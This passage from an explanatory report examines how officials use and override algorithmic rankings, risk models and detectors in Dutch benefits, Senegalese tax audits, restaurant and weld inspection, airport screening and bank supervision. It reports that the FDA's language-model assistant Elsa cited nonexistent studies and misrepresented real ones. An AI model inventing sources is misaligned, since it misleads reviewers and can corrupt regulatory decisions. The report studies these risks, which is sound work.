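The report's description fits the evidence better. The debts were large because the rules were harsh, and the model helps to explain who was checked. If the office had chosen files at random, the mother who was €100 short would have been less likely to be checked, but she could still have lost €9,600. If the office had kept the model but asked her only for a proportionate correction, she would have had a delay and a small debt.

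The finance ministry found that applicants with family incomes below €20,000, without a partner or without Dutch citizenship were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest risk scores. In a 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, it reported the same pattern among the people officials had checked. This may be partly because low-income families receive the largest benefits, but the ministry said it could not rule out bias in the model or in the way staff used it.

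The evidence of overreliance is stronger for the managers than for the officials who checked the files. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of files and the yield, but had thought too little about the model's purpose and overall output. They did not properly examine whom it was selecting until late 2019, more than six years after its introduction. Managers could have noticed the pattern in the rankings, which no official could have seen in a single file.

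### Three experiments with a teacher's score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested how people respond to such scores in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a secondary school and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the predictions were 95% accurate.

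The scores always conflicted with the written assessments. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed assessment, while another teacher had the negative one. Participants followed the score if they let go of the teacher with the 4.

The first experiment had 605 participants and the second had 904, all members of the public. They were a reasonable choice for this task because parents and other volunteers can sit on Dutch school boards. The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies. The table shows how many participants followed the score.

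| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the experiments found that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert. The differences among members of the public were small and could be due to chance. The civil servants showed algorithm aversion. They were clearly less likely to follow a score when it came from an algorithm than when the same score came from a human expert.

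Most participants in every group dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment, so they did not ignore contrary evidence in front of them. The few who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score may not all have been deferring to it. Across the first two experiments, 7% to 9% dismissed the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst assessment, so some people may have chosen carelessly or for their own reasons. A group that saw no scores would have shown how many people dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher anyway.

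It is also unclear whether following the score was a mistake. If the score really was 95% accurate, a sensible board member might give it more weight than a few remarks from a personnel officer. The experiments compare responses to two sources of advice, but they have no correct answers against which to measure overreliance.

### When the advice fits a stereotype

In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. The researchers analysed only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third. The table shows how many of them let that teacher go.

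| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

When results for human and algorithmic advice were combined, 12.3% of participants from the public followed the low score if the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as evidence of selective adherence to both kinds of advice. But the result is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and it was no longer reliable when they excluded participants who had not read the task properly.

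Most of the difference also came from the group with human experts. With the algorithm, the surname changed the result by only one percentage point. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms reduce discrimination. It also provides little direct evidence that people follow an algorithm more readily when its advice fits a stereotype.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan surname go. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal, and about a third of them mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of government use of algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms.

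One result supports their explanation of the wariness. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the human experts, a difference that could be due to chance. But a real difference is harder to detect in this smaller group, and people who know about government algorithms may differ from others in many ways.

The civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially since the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. Some may not have trusted the researchers' promise of anonymity. Professional training could also explain the result, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it because other studies have found discrimination by trained officials. They had no comparable data on civil servants from before the scandal, so the experiment can't separate these explanations or show how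 long any effect of the scandal lasted.

### A single decision and a monthly caseload

The experiments tested whether people would dismiss contrary evidence that, as in Skitka's written scenarios, was already in front of them. An official checking the Polish mother's application had to find out whether she had paid her contribution, and could stop looking too early. The experiments can't show how often officials do that.

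Participants also had to let one teacher go, whereas the official could approve the mother's application. They made a single imaginary decision, with no recovery target or backlog. Nobody would hold them to account for it, though a follow-up study changed this. They saw the score but had no experience with the algorithm that produced it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people might defer more after working with a reliable system for a long time, as pilots do.

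For these reasons, the experiments don't show whether the benefits officials had automation bias. They do provide evidence against the simpler claim that people follow a number more readily just because an algorithm produced it.

### After the model

The benefits office removed the citizenship feature from the childcare version of the model in October 2018, but only because the feature no longer helped to predict errors. The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle objections and complaints. Its managers formally ended the model in July 2020, after finding that it did not comply with European data protection law.

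The office then began developing a replacement, the *behandelkeuzemodel* ("treatment choice model"). It was still being piloted in February 2022, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). In the same letter, the state secretary told parliament for the first time about another model, meant to predict problematic repayments.

In its 2021 letter, the ministry said that data specialists needed regular feedback from the officials who check files. Those officials may know, for example, that a childminder across the city is often the only one with a free place. But unless they know that the distance feature led the model to select a file, they cannot tell the specialists that the feature is misleading.

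## Tax auditors and safety inspectors guided by rankings and defect detectors

The Dutch benefits officials checked files that a model had picked for them. Many tax and safety inspectors have more freedom. Some get a ranked list of firms or restaurants and can skip the ones at the top. Others use a tool that marks possible defects in an image and choose how closely to look at the rest.

In two field studies, inspectors often departed from a ranking. Their own choices turned out better than the ranking in one study but not in the other.

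### Two lists of firms in Senegal

Until 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. From 2018, about half of the firms in the annual programme were selected using a risk score, as Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*. The researchers built the score with the country's tax administration, and the people who received it were inspectors auditing real firms.

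Suppose an importer in Dakar declares sales of 200 million CFA francs, but customs records show it imported goods worth 350 million. The score counts this as a discrepancy, a conflict between what a firm declares and what others have recorded about it. It also counts anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms in its sector. Discrepancies get more weight, because a firm with low profits may simply be badly run. The points from the past four years add up to a single number used to rank the firms in each tax office.

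This was a fixed formula rather than a machine-learning model because the administration had few digitised results from past audits to train a model on, and the researchers wanted inspectors to understand why a firm scored highly. They tried a machine-learning model early on, and it predicted past evasion about as accurately as the formula.

According to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), the inspectors proposed their firms first, without knowing the algorithm's choices. The researchers then took the same number of firms from the top of the algorithm's ranking in each office. Only 16 of the 317 full audits in the registered plan were of firms that both the inspectors and the algorithm had chosen.

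In a full audit, a team of inspectors works at the firm's premises and can request documents for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector reviews the firm's returns at the office. For each full audit that the algorithm chose, the inspectors received the three main reasons for the firm's score. Their spreadsheets labelled these cases "New methods", so they could tell them apart from the cases that they or their managers had picked. The head of the administration urged them to alternate between the algorithm's cases and the others, but nobody could make them, and their pay did not depend on it.

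### Which audits the inspectors started

Inspectors in this experiment could override the ranking by never opening a file. The table shows how many full audits each method selected and the share inspectors started, calculated from the counts in the 2022 paper.

| Year | Chosen by the algorithm | Started | Chosen by inspectors | Started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 159 | 64% | 149 | 83% |
| 2019 | 144 | 45% | 198 | 58% |
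| 2020 | 148 | 21% | 186 | 35% |
| All three years | 451 | 44% | 533 | 57% |

Inspectors left unopened 56% of the algorithm's cases and 43% of the cases they had chosen themselves. Over the same three years, they started 419 full audits of firms on neither list. A plan drawn up in January evidently had limited influence on what inspectors did over the rest of the year, whoever had drawn it up. Only the difference of 13 percentage points between the two rates could reflect aversion to the algorithm's score.

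The difference was smaller for desk audits, where inspectors started 18% of the algorithm's cases and 24% of their own. In 2020 they started about 5% of each.

The inspectors turned down the algorithm's firms selectively. The score worked best when the administration had outside records on a firm, such as customs data or payments from the state, but it had these for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 estimates for full audits, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to start the algorithm's cases than their own when a firm had no outside records, but only about one point less likely when it had them.

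The results of the audits followed the same pattern. When there were no outside records, full audits of the algorithm's cases were about 11 percentage points less likely than those of the inspectors' own cases to end in a demand for more tax, but they were about 10 points more likely to when there were such records. So the inspectors were most reluctant to take on the algorithm's cases where its score was based on the least information. However, these comparisons cover only audits that were started, and inspectors may have started only the most promising of the algorithm's cases.

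Lawyers, notaries, doctors and other regulated professionals may be an exception. Inspectors started 10 of the 46 full audits that the algorithm chose in this group, compared with 18 of the 30 they chose themselves. Yet the algorithm's cases led to larger initial tax demands. The inspectors may have been passing over good cases, although ten audits are too few to rely on.

The researchers also tested whether inspectors would use the score more if they had more information. For randomly chosen desk audits, they gave the inspector the main risk indicators or the firm's data in a readable spreadsheet. This raised the share of audits started by about 3.5 percentage points, but inspectors were no more likely to find unpaid tax.

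### What the audits found

The 2022 results on yield were preliminary because many outcomes were still missing. They showed no reliable difference between the two methods in the amounts inspectors demanded. A later version, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), is less favorable to the algorithm. Cases selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to go ahead than those chosen by inspectors, led to 47% less detected evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, although reducing it is a common argument for taking the choice away from inspectors.

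The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Another version of the abstract by Bachas and colleagues puts it at 89% instead of 47%, with an 18-point gap in the share of audits carried out. The lower figures also appear in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), for which World Bank staff reran the analysis. Rerunning the code helps catch calculation errors, but it can't show which method of measuring evasion is best. In both versions, the inspectors' cases turned up more evasion.

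Part of the reason is that inspectors chose bigger firms, with average sales 50–80% higher than those of the firms the algorithm chose. A large firm can owe a lot of tax even if it hides only a small share of its income. But inspectors almost never picked firms that declared sales below 16 million CFA francs a year (about €25,000). Some firms declare that little because they hide most of their sales, and under the old system they could expect never to be inspected.

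Inspectors may also have found less in the algorithm's cases because they put less effort into them. In the 2019 programme in the Dakar region, they spent an average of 41 days on cases that they or their managers chose and 19 days on cases that the algorithm chose. Bigger firms take longer to audit, so the difference doesn't prove that inspectors tried less hard. But an inspector who expects to find nothing and stops early will find less than one who keeps going. The lower yield could therefore reflect a poor ranking, less effort, or both.

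Bachas and colleagues favor the first explanation. They attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. An inspector who has worked in one district for years may know which builder pays workers in cash, which none of the databases behind the score would show.

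The experiment also does not establish algorithm aversion, because inspectors might have been just as slow to start a case that a human colleague had picked.

Algorithms have done better at other tax work. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), a study of the new property tax census in Dakar, found that algorithms valued property more accurately than officials who used their own judgment. A building's size and location explain much of its value, and owners can't easily hide them.

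Using records of past audits, Italian researchers estimated that replacing the least productive 10% of tax audits with cases chosen by a trained algorithm would have raised detected evasion by 38%, according to the IGC, a research centre that works on economic growth. No inspector had to agree to the swap, so the estimate assumes that inspectors would open every file on the new list and work on it as hard as on the old ones. The Senegalese figures give reason to doubt that assumption.

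### Restaurant inspectors with a better ranking

In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) found nearly the reverse of the Senegalese result. They evaluated a pilot in which an inspections department gave its inspectors rankings of restaurants. One ranking used only the average number of violations inspectors had previously found at each restaurant. The other came from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on past violations and Yelp reviews.

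Both rankings, even the simple one, predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did. An estimate made before the pilot suggested that the more elaborate model could make inspections about 40% more efficient.

These gains did not lead to better decisions, because inspectors often overrode the recommendations. They did so partly for reasons that predicted violations don't reflect. For instance, an inspector might skip a restaurant at the top of the list to visit one that is long overdue, or to avoid driving across the city for a single visit. Such reasons would justify an override if it helped the department meet its other objectives, but Kim and colleagues found no improvement on those either.

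The overrides therefore mainly kept the department from improving as much as it could have. Suppose its inspectors find serious violations in 50 of every 100 restaurants they choose themselves, and would find them in 70 if they followed the ranking. If they follow it for half of their visits and choose the rest themselves, they find violations in 60. The department has paid for the ranking but gets only half of the benefit, and a manager who compares 60 with 50 might well call the project a success.

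Inspectors elsewhere have similar freedom. In a 2022 draft of the study, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues reported interviews with 29 departments. Many had run similar pilots, and all of them left inspectors considerable authority to decide. (The published article draws on 55 departments.)

Differences in the data probably explain much of why overrides did little harm in Senegal but a lot in restaurant inspections. A restaurant's past violations are a direct record of what the department wants to predict, whereas most Senegalese firms had no outside records to check their declarations against. To learn whether its inspectors' overrides help, a department would have to compare what they find at the places they choose with what they find at the places they would rather have skipped.

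### Audit selection at the US tax agency

Two official bodies have recently reviewed how the IRS uses AI, including to select returns for audit. The agency had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The public can't see 65 of them, which were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development. A supplement from GAO (2026) gives details of 57. Most of the 126 were still in development, though the IRS already used AI to help select audits.

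GAO found that after staff cuts, the IRS had too few skilled employees to support its existing AI tools or develop new ones, and had no plan to close the gap. Its inventory of AI uses was also incomplete. If the specialists have left, an examiner who suspects that a model keeps sending her the wrong returns has nobody to investigate the problem, so she can only work the cases or skip them.

In May 2025 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, reported that the IRS could use examination results when selecting cases with AI (*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, 2025). It also called for better processes to evaluate how the models perform. A model that is never updated with the results of its cases will keep selecting the same kinds of false alarm.

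Examination results, however, depend partly on how much work the examiner does. If American examiners spent half as long on a model's cases as on their own, as the Senegalese inspectors did, many of the model's correct selections would be recorded as "no change". A model retrained on those results would then be less likely to select similar returns, even though the originals did contain errors. The agency would therefore need to record how much work went into each examination as well as what it found.

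The IRS has also piloted AI for choosing returns for its National Research Program, which it uses to estimate misreporting. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, the agency had not finished documenting several elements of these models, and it has since taken steps to do so. Missing documentation is especially harmful in this program because, when a model makes some returns more likely to be audited than others, statisticians can correct for the difference only if they know each return's chance of selection.

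### Marked and unmarked regions

Defect detectors give the inspector a different choice. To examine the welds in a steel pipe with ultrasound, for example, an inspector uses a probe that sends pulses of sound into the metal and records the echoes. Intact metal returns an echo from the far wall of the pipe, and a crack returns an earlier one. Software turns the echoes into an image and draws a box around anything that could be a crack.

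When the software marks a region, the inspector looks at the signal inside the box and decides whether it comes from a crack or from something harmless, such as the edge of the weld. If it is a crack, she measures it and checks the length against the permitted limit. She has no such task in the unmarked regions. To check them, she would have to read the signal from the beginning, as if she had no software, over many metres of weld that are nearly all sound.

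The table follows one invented batch of welds with 100 cracks, of which the tool marks 90.

| | Cracks missed without the tool | Cracks missed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cracks that the tool marks | 10 | 2 |
| 10 cracks that the tool does not mark | 5 | 8 |
| All 100 cracks | 15 | 10 |

With the tool, the inspector misses 2% of the marked cracks and 80% of the unmarked ones. The tool causes only part of that difference, because the cracks that software fails to mark are often faint, and she would have missed half of them without it. Using the tool raises her misses among the unmarked cracks from five to eight. Her total misses still fall from 15 to 10, and total errors also fell in the flight simulation.

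The weld inspector's employer would have trouble noticing the three extra misses, because her report is the same whether she studied an unmarked stretch of pipe and found nothing or didn't look at it. A restaurant inspector's omissions are easier to notice, since the department can compare the list with her visits and ask why she skipped the first name. Software could log which parts of the image the weld inspector enlarged and for how long. That would reveal some of the stretches she never opened, but not the ones she had on the screen without taking them in.

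Inspectors who use rankings can similarly overlook firms near the bottom. In Senegal, the inspectors wrote their own list before they saw the algorithm's, so the ranking could not stop them from thinking of firms it had placed low. A weld inspector who sees the detector's boxes as soon as the image opens has no chance to judge the image independently first.

### Detectors for metal, composites and baggage

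The simplest ultrasonic defect detectors mark every echo above a set strength. Such rules work poorly on complex or noisy signals and need frequent adjustment by hand, according to Tunukovic et al. (2025), who apply machine learning to ultrasonic scans of carbon-fibre aircraft parts in *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*. Raising the limit removes false marks but also hides weak echoes from real defects. An inspector who has complained about false marks will notice at once that there are fewer, but may never learn of the defects that the higher limit hides.

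A neural network that the US Air Force used to inspect part of its C-130 transport fleet occasionally produced false marks where the structure around a fastener was unusual. Inspectors therefore had to review the raw data as well as the results, and they received training in what to look for. The developers also changed the software to highlight places where the signal was too weak or cut off to judge properly. Without this change, an unmarked area could mean either that the tool had found no defect or that the signal was inadequate.

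The psychologist Marija Bertović studied how people use such aids at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), she distinguishes misuse of an automated aid, relying on it without regard to its limits, from disuse, neglecting it because of too little trust. A weld inspector might, for example, misuse the software by passing a crack because it was not marked, or disuse it by dismissing a correct mark. Bertović's experiment with an aid for evaluating test data found signs of both misuse and disuse.

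Airport security provides evidence about people dismissing correct marks from detection software. In *Automation in Airport Security X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested explosives-detection software with working screeners from two international airports. In one arrangement, the software marked a suspicious area and the screener decided whether to clear the bag. In the other, an alarm counted as a decision against the bag, and the screener could not cancel it.

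The second arrangement detected more explosives but raised slightly more false alarms, so screeners with the final say must have cleared some bags in which the software had correctly found an explosive. The marks still made screeners with less than a year in the job much better at finding both complete bombs and bare explosive material, which can look like an ordinary object on an X-ray image. Experienced screeners already found most of the bombs and improved only on bare explosives.

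A screener can also miss a bomb in a bag that sets off no alarm. Very few real bags contain a bomb, so the rare-target effect would make her more likely to miss one even without software. An alarm that works well gives her another reason to look less carefully when it does not sound. Taking away her power to cancel alarms does not help with these bags.

### Invented studies at the US drug regulator

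Some tools now combine search, drafted findings and rankings. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and inspects the factories that make them, gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to identify high-priority inspection targets.

The following month, CNN reported complaints from current and former FDA employees. Some said that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist or had misrepresented real ones, and that they had to spend time checking its output. Others found it useful for summarising documents and meetings. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could invent things, as other language models do. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said that he had not heard those particular concerns, and that staff did not have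 to use Elsa if they did not find it useful.

Making the tool optional helps employees who already distrust it, but those who trust it will keep using it and are more likely to pass on an invented study. The complaints came from people who had caught the errors, so they don't show how many other errors went unnoticed or whether any affected a decision about a medicine.

A reviewer with enough time can expose an invented study by searching for its title, as with the references in Deloitte's report. There is no similar check for a dangerous factory that Elsa leaves off a list of inspection targets. The FDA would learn of the mistake only if it inspected the factory for some other reason or if patients came to harm.

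## Bank supervisors and automated warnings

American bank examiners eventually visit every insured bank, whether or not software has flagged it. An automated warning mostly affects how soon they come and what they look at first. Supervisors have published a lot about the warning tools but very little about how examiners respond to the warnings.

### In the office and at the bank

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and supervises many of the smaller ones. The law requires an on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for some banks. The FDIC inspector general's *Offsite Reviews of 1- and 2-Rated Institutions Summary* points out that a bank's condition may change between examinations. Staff therefore also review banks off-site, using the quarterly financial reports that banks file.

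During an examination, a team reads loan files, questions managers and compares the bank's records with what it reported. The team then rates the bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) and tells it what to fix.

Supervisory technology can help examiners at each stage of their work. In the office, early-warning models estimate which banks are likely to weaken, and anomaly checks flag odd figures in banks' reports. At the bank, examiners can use text search to find passages in its documents or in past examination findings. Language models can then draft the letter to the bank.

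### One warning, from the bank's report to the letter

In the 2000s, the FDIC used a statistical model, simpler than most of today's AI, to help draw up a quarterly list of banks for review. The list covered only banks rated 1 or 2. A bank went on it if the model gave at least a 35% probability that its rating would fall to 3 or worse at the next examination, or if it was growing faster than about 98% of banks.

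Suppose a small bank with a rating of 2 has doubled its lending to property developers. One large developer has stopped paying, but the bank still classed that loan as sound in its report for 31 March. The model gives the bank a 41% probability of a downgrade because of its rapid growth. The model can't account for the missed payments, because the report doesn't show them.

A case manager, who monitors this bank from the office, has until about mid-August to write her analysis, four and a half months after the date of the figures. She might decide that the growth is harmless or leave the question for the next regular examination. If she asks for an earlier visit instead, the examiners could find the missed payments in a sample of loan files and write to the bank to demand a larger loan-loss allowance.

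The warning could have failed at several points before that letter.

| Point | What a person can accept or dismiss | What may never reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the report | The bank's explanation of an odd figure | A false figure that fits the usual pattern |
| Model's cut-off | Nothing, because the cut-off is automatic | A bank with a 34% probability |
| Office review | The warning | A risk that the bank's figures don't cover |
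| Planning the visit | The request for an earlier or deeper examination | Loans outside the sample |
| Examination | Managers' account of a late payment | A document that the search tool doesn't return |
| Letter | The drafted findings | A finding that the draft omits |

The case manager's decision is the easiest one to check later because she has to write it down. FDIC OIG reported that when staff identified a new concern at a bank rated 1 or 2, the agency changed its plans in time and the new plans worked. But that result covers only concerns that were identified, so it doesn't show how often staff wrongly dismissed a warning or how many weak banks never appeared on the list.

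### The tools in use

GAO's 2025 report on AI in financial services draws on American regulators' own inventories, and the regulators mostly described older kinds of AI. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) uses AI to predict what each credit union, a bank owned by its customers, will put in its quarterly report, and flags figures outside the predicted range. Staff then ask the credit union to review those figures and correct them if necessary. The NCUA also uses AI in stress tests, which estimate whether larger credit unions would have enough capital in a bad economy.

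Federal Reserve examiners used to review a bank's examination documents by hand and now use AI to search them. Most collections hold from 100 to more than 1,000 documents, some over 100 pages long. Officials said the tool lets examiners concentrate on more complex work. As with patent search, though, an examiner can't easily tell what the tool missed.

The European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities together supervise the largest banks in the euro area. ECB slides list tools such as Agora, a single store for data from banks' reports, and Delphi, which combines market indicators with news. Heimdall reads thousands of applications from people who want to run banks. The consultancy iason adds that Athena searches and summarises documents, and that Medusa helps staff manage their findings.

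Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, surveyed 42 financial authorities for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Thirty-two were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI in supervision, but only 12 were already using it. They mostly used it to summarise and translate documents and to draft inspection reports, decisions and letters, often with public tools such as ChatGPT.

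Some projects in development go further. One authority is building a tool to assess recovery plans, in which large banks explain how they would survive a crisis. The tool checks whether a plan contains the required elements, classifies them, gives reasons and marks what needs further review. Supervisors make the final evaluation, but a supervisor who reads only the marked parts could miss a problem in the rest, which would be an omission error.

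### How many authorities use AI

The adoption figures vary widely because the surveys count different things. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 48% of 130 authorities were only exploring AI or hardly using it, 33% were piloting it, and about 20% had gone further. For supervision and inspection processes, 5 of 108 authorities had fully deployed an AI tool and 21 were piloting one. For monitoring whether firms had enough capital and cash, 5 of 89 had fully deployed a tool and 10 were piloting one.

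By contrast, Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three quarters of institutions used AI, up from 24% a year earlier. Only 35 institutions provided data, so some of the increase may come from differences in which institutions responded each year. Summarising documents was the most common use, and an authority counts as a user if its staff summarise reports with a chatbot, even if it has no early-warning model.

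Supervisory technology as a whole is more common than AI. *The SupTech Pulse*, a newsletter from the Cambridge SupTech Lab, reported live tools at 171 authorities in 107 countries in 2024. By 2025 the Lab counted 197 authorities in 140 countries, according to *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* by CGAP, an organisation that promotes access to finance in poorer countries.

According to CGAP's summary, 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging and developing ones use AI-powered tools. Its main text gives the same percentages for supervisory technology of any kind, which fits the other surveys better. In emerging and developing economies, 30% of 120 authorities were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis, up from 17% in 2024.

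Old computer systems hold many authorities back. BIS's *High expectation but low integration?* (2026) found that almost half of the authorities it surveyed still had fragmented supervision systems. An examiner at one of these authorities might see a model's warning in one program and have to look for last year's findings in another, which would make the warning harder to check.

### What human review means

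The regulators agree that people should make the decisions. All the American regulators that used AI in December 2024 told GAO that they always combined its outputs with other information. None then used generative AI for supervision, although some were considering it. According to a summary by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the World Bank advises that supervisors must keep final authority and be able to explain their reasons, and warns that overreliance could severely weaken supervision.

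The ECB wants its supervisory teams to exercise judgement, and it uses digital tools to direct resources to the areas that matter most. These aims can conflict because a tool that directs resources also influences which problems the teams judge.

These policies don't measure how much case managers rely on the warnings. A case manager who spends an hour testing a warning and one who glances at last year's rating and agrees have both combined the warning with other information. A written explanation is also weaker evidence of independent thought if a language model drafted it.

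*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability* (2023) argues that limiting AI to advice may make less difference than authorities hope, because the system can choose which options to present. As trust grows, an authority could come to depend on a system it doesn't fully understand and can't safely switch off. This prediction concerns systems much more capable than a search tool or a list of flagged banks, and the surveys show little sign of such dependence so far. In most authorities that Prenio found using generative AI, supervisors could decide whether to use it, and only one authority had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

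### What is known about examiners' reliance

No published experiment appears to have tested which warnings working bank examiners follow when some are right and some are wrong. The supervisors' publications described above give no figures on how often examiners dismiss a warning or how often they are right to dismiss it.

The surveys contain hints of both overreliance and underuse. CGAP lists automation bias among the main risks for supervisors and thinks it may be greater where staff have less experience, but CGAP does not measure it. The authorities in Prenio's survey named user acceptance and inaccurate information as the two main challenges in adopting generative AI for supervision. Low acceptance could mean that staff dismiss useful tools, or that they have noticed the tools' mistakes.

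Money-laundering monitoring would be a close comparison, because bank analysts work through queues of automated alerts, but the available figures on it also measure adoption rather than how people treat the alerts. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 27% of authorities were piloting or using AI to supervise banks' controls against money laundering.

The nearest evidence therefore comes from the airport screeners who overrode correct alarms and the students in Skitka's flight simulation who missed events that their automated aid did not flag. Unlike either group, bank examiners have months to consider a case and can question the bank's managers, so these error rates can't be applied to them.

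### Many false flags, and a quiet dashboard

An early-warning model cannot warn early without producing some false alarms. Even if the FDIC model's probabilities had been exactly right, 65 of every 100 banks with a 35% probability of a downgrade would have kept their good rating. A case manager who looked into all 100 would usually have found nothing wrong.

Suppose a supervisor oversees 4,000 banks, 100 of which will get into serious trouble within a year. Its model flags 80 of those 100 and 195 (5%) of the 3,900 healthy banks, so only 29% of the 275 flags are correct. If examiners get used to false flags and dismiss half of all flags because they can't tell which are correct, they will act on only about 40 of the troubled banks.

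A more sensitive model could make this worse. Suppose the new version flags 90 of the troubled banks but also 15% of the healthy ones. Examiners would then get 675 flags, of which 13% would be correct. If they respond by dismissing 60% of the flags instead of half, they will act on 36 troubled banks, four fewer than before. The model's developers would still report an improvement, because it flags ten more troubled banks than the old version.

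An examiner can sensibly dismiss a flag if she can see why it is wrong. She can check a warning that cites the bank's loans to developers, but when a warning gives only a probability, she has little to go on except her memory of how often such warnings were false alarms.

Mistaken flags can also harm banks' customers. CGAP describes research by Degryse and colleagues (2025) on Brazil's central bank, whose supervisory technology exposed inconsistencies in how banks reported risk. The banks then lent less to weaker firms, although the supervisor had not told them to take less risk. If a bank reacted the same way to a mistaken flag, its borrowers could lose credit before an examiner corrected the mistake.

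An examiner who dismisses a true flag could also read too much into the absence of one. In the first version of the example, the model leaves 3,725 banks unflagged, and 20 of them are heading for trouble. That is about one in 186, compared with one in 40 among all banks, so an examiner is right to find the absence of a flag somewhat reassuring. But she would be wrong to assume that an unflagged bank has no problems and skip the checks that might have revealed those 20.

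### Warnings based on what banks report

Changing the cut-off would not help with the developer loan that the bank reported as sound, because the model uses the bank's own figures. The NCUA's anomaly check has a similar limit. It can catch a misplaced digit, but a credit union that understates its bad loans by a similar amount every quarter could stay inside the predicted range. The check would, however, flag a true but unusual figure, which the institution then gets the first chance to explain.

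Reports from outsiders can share this weakness. One authority in Prenio's survey uses a language model to summarise reports by payment companies' external auditors and to classify how well each company complies with the rules. Supervisors see the results on a dashboard and use them to choose which companies to examine. If the auditor overlooked a breach, even an accurate summary will omit it.

Other risks never enter the data. CGAP warns that a model may draw supervisors' attention away from lenders that don't have to report, or that report poor data. The ECB's Delphi uses news and market prices, which don't depend on a bank's report to its supervisor. These sources help less with a small bank that has no traded shares and rarely appears in the news.

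Bank examiners also visit banks that the model didn't flag, and reading the loan files there can reveal problems that a bank's report concealed. Supervisors can therefore check what the model missed, which is harder for tax and restaurant inspectors who choose whom to visit. The check would still undercount the misses if examiners knew which banks had no flag and read fewer files there.

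## Time pressure and production quotas

US patent examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application, while bank examiners can take months over a case. When the patent office gives its examiners less time, they search less and grant more patents, a pattern that predates today's AI search tools. In experiments, people under time pressure usually rely more on automated advice, but they do not always accept more of its errors.

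### When a check pays for the reviewer

Checking an AI output takes time from other work, and it helps only if the output is wrong and the check reveals the error. A reviewer who considered only their own costs would check when

p × r × L > t

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, r is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the reviewer's own loss from a missed error, and t is the time the check takes. L and t are both in hours.

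Suppose an AI tool gets 2% of lease summaries wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and a missed error would lead to 20 hours of rework for the auditor. On average, checking a summary saves the auditor 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2 hours of rework, so it saves time overall only if the check takes less than 12 minutes.

When a tool makes fewer errors, each check is worth less time. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and a new version of the tool gets only 1.5% of summaries wrong. The check is now worth only 9 minutes, so the auditor stops doing it. In 1,000 summaries, the old tool made 20 errors and the auditor caught 10 of them. The new tool makes 15 and the auditor catches none, so five more errors get through. Without checks, the new tool would improve the result only if it made fewer than 10 errors.

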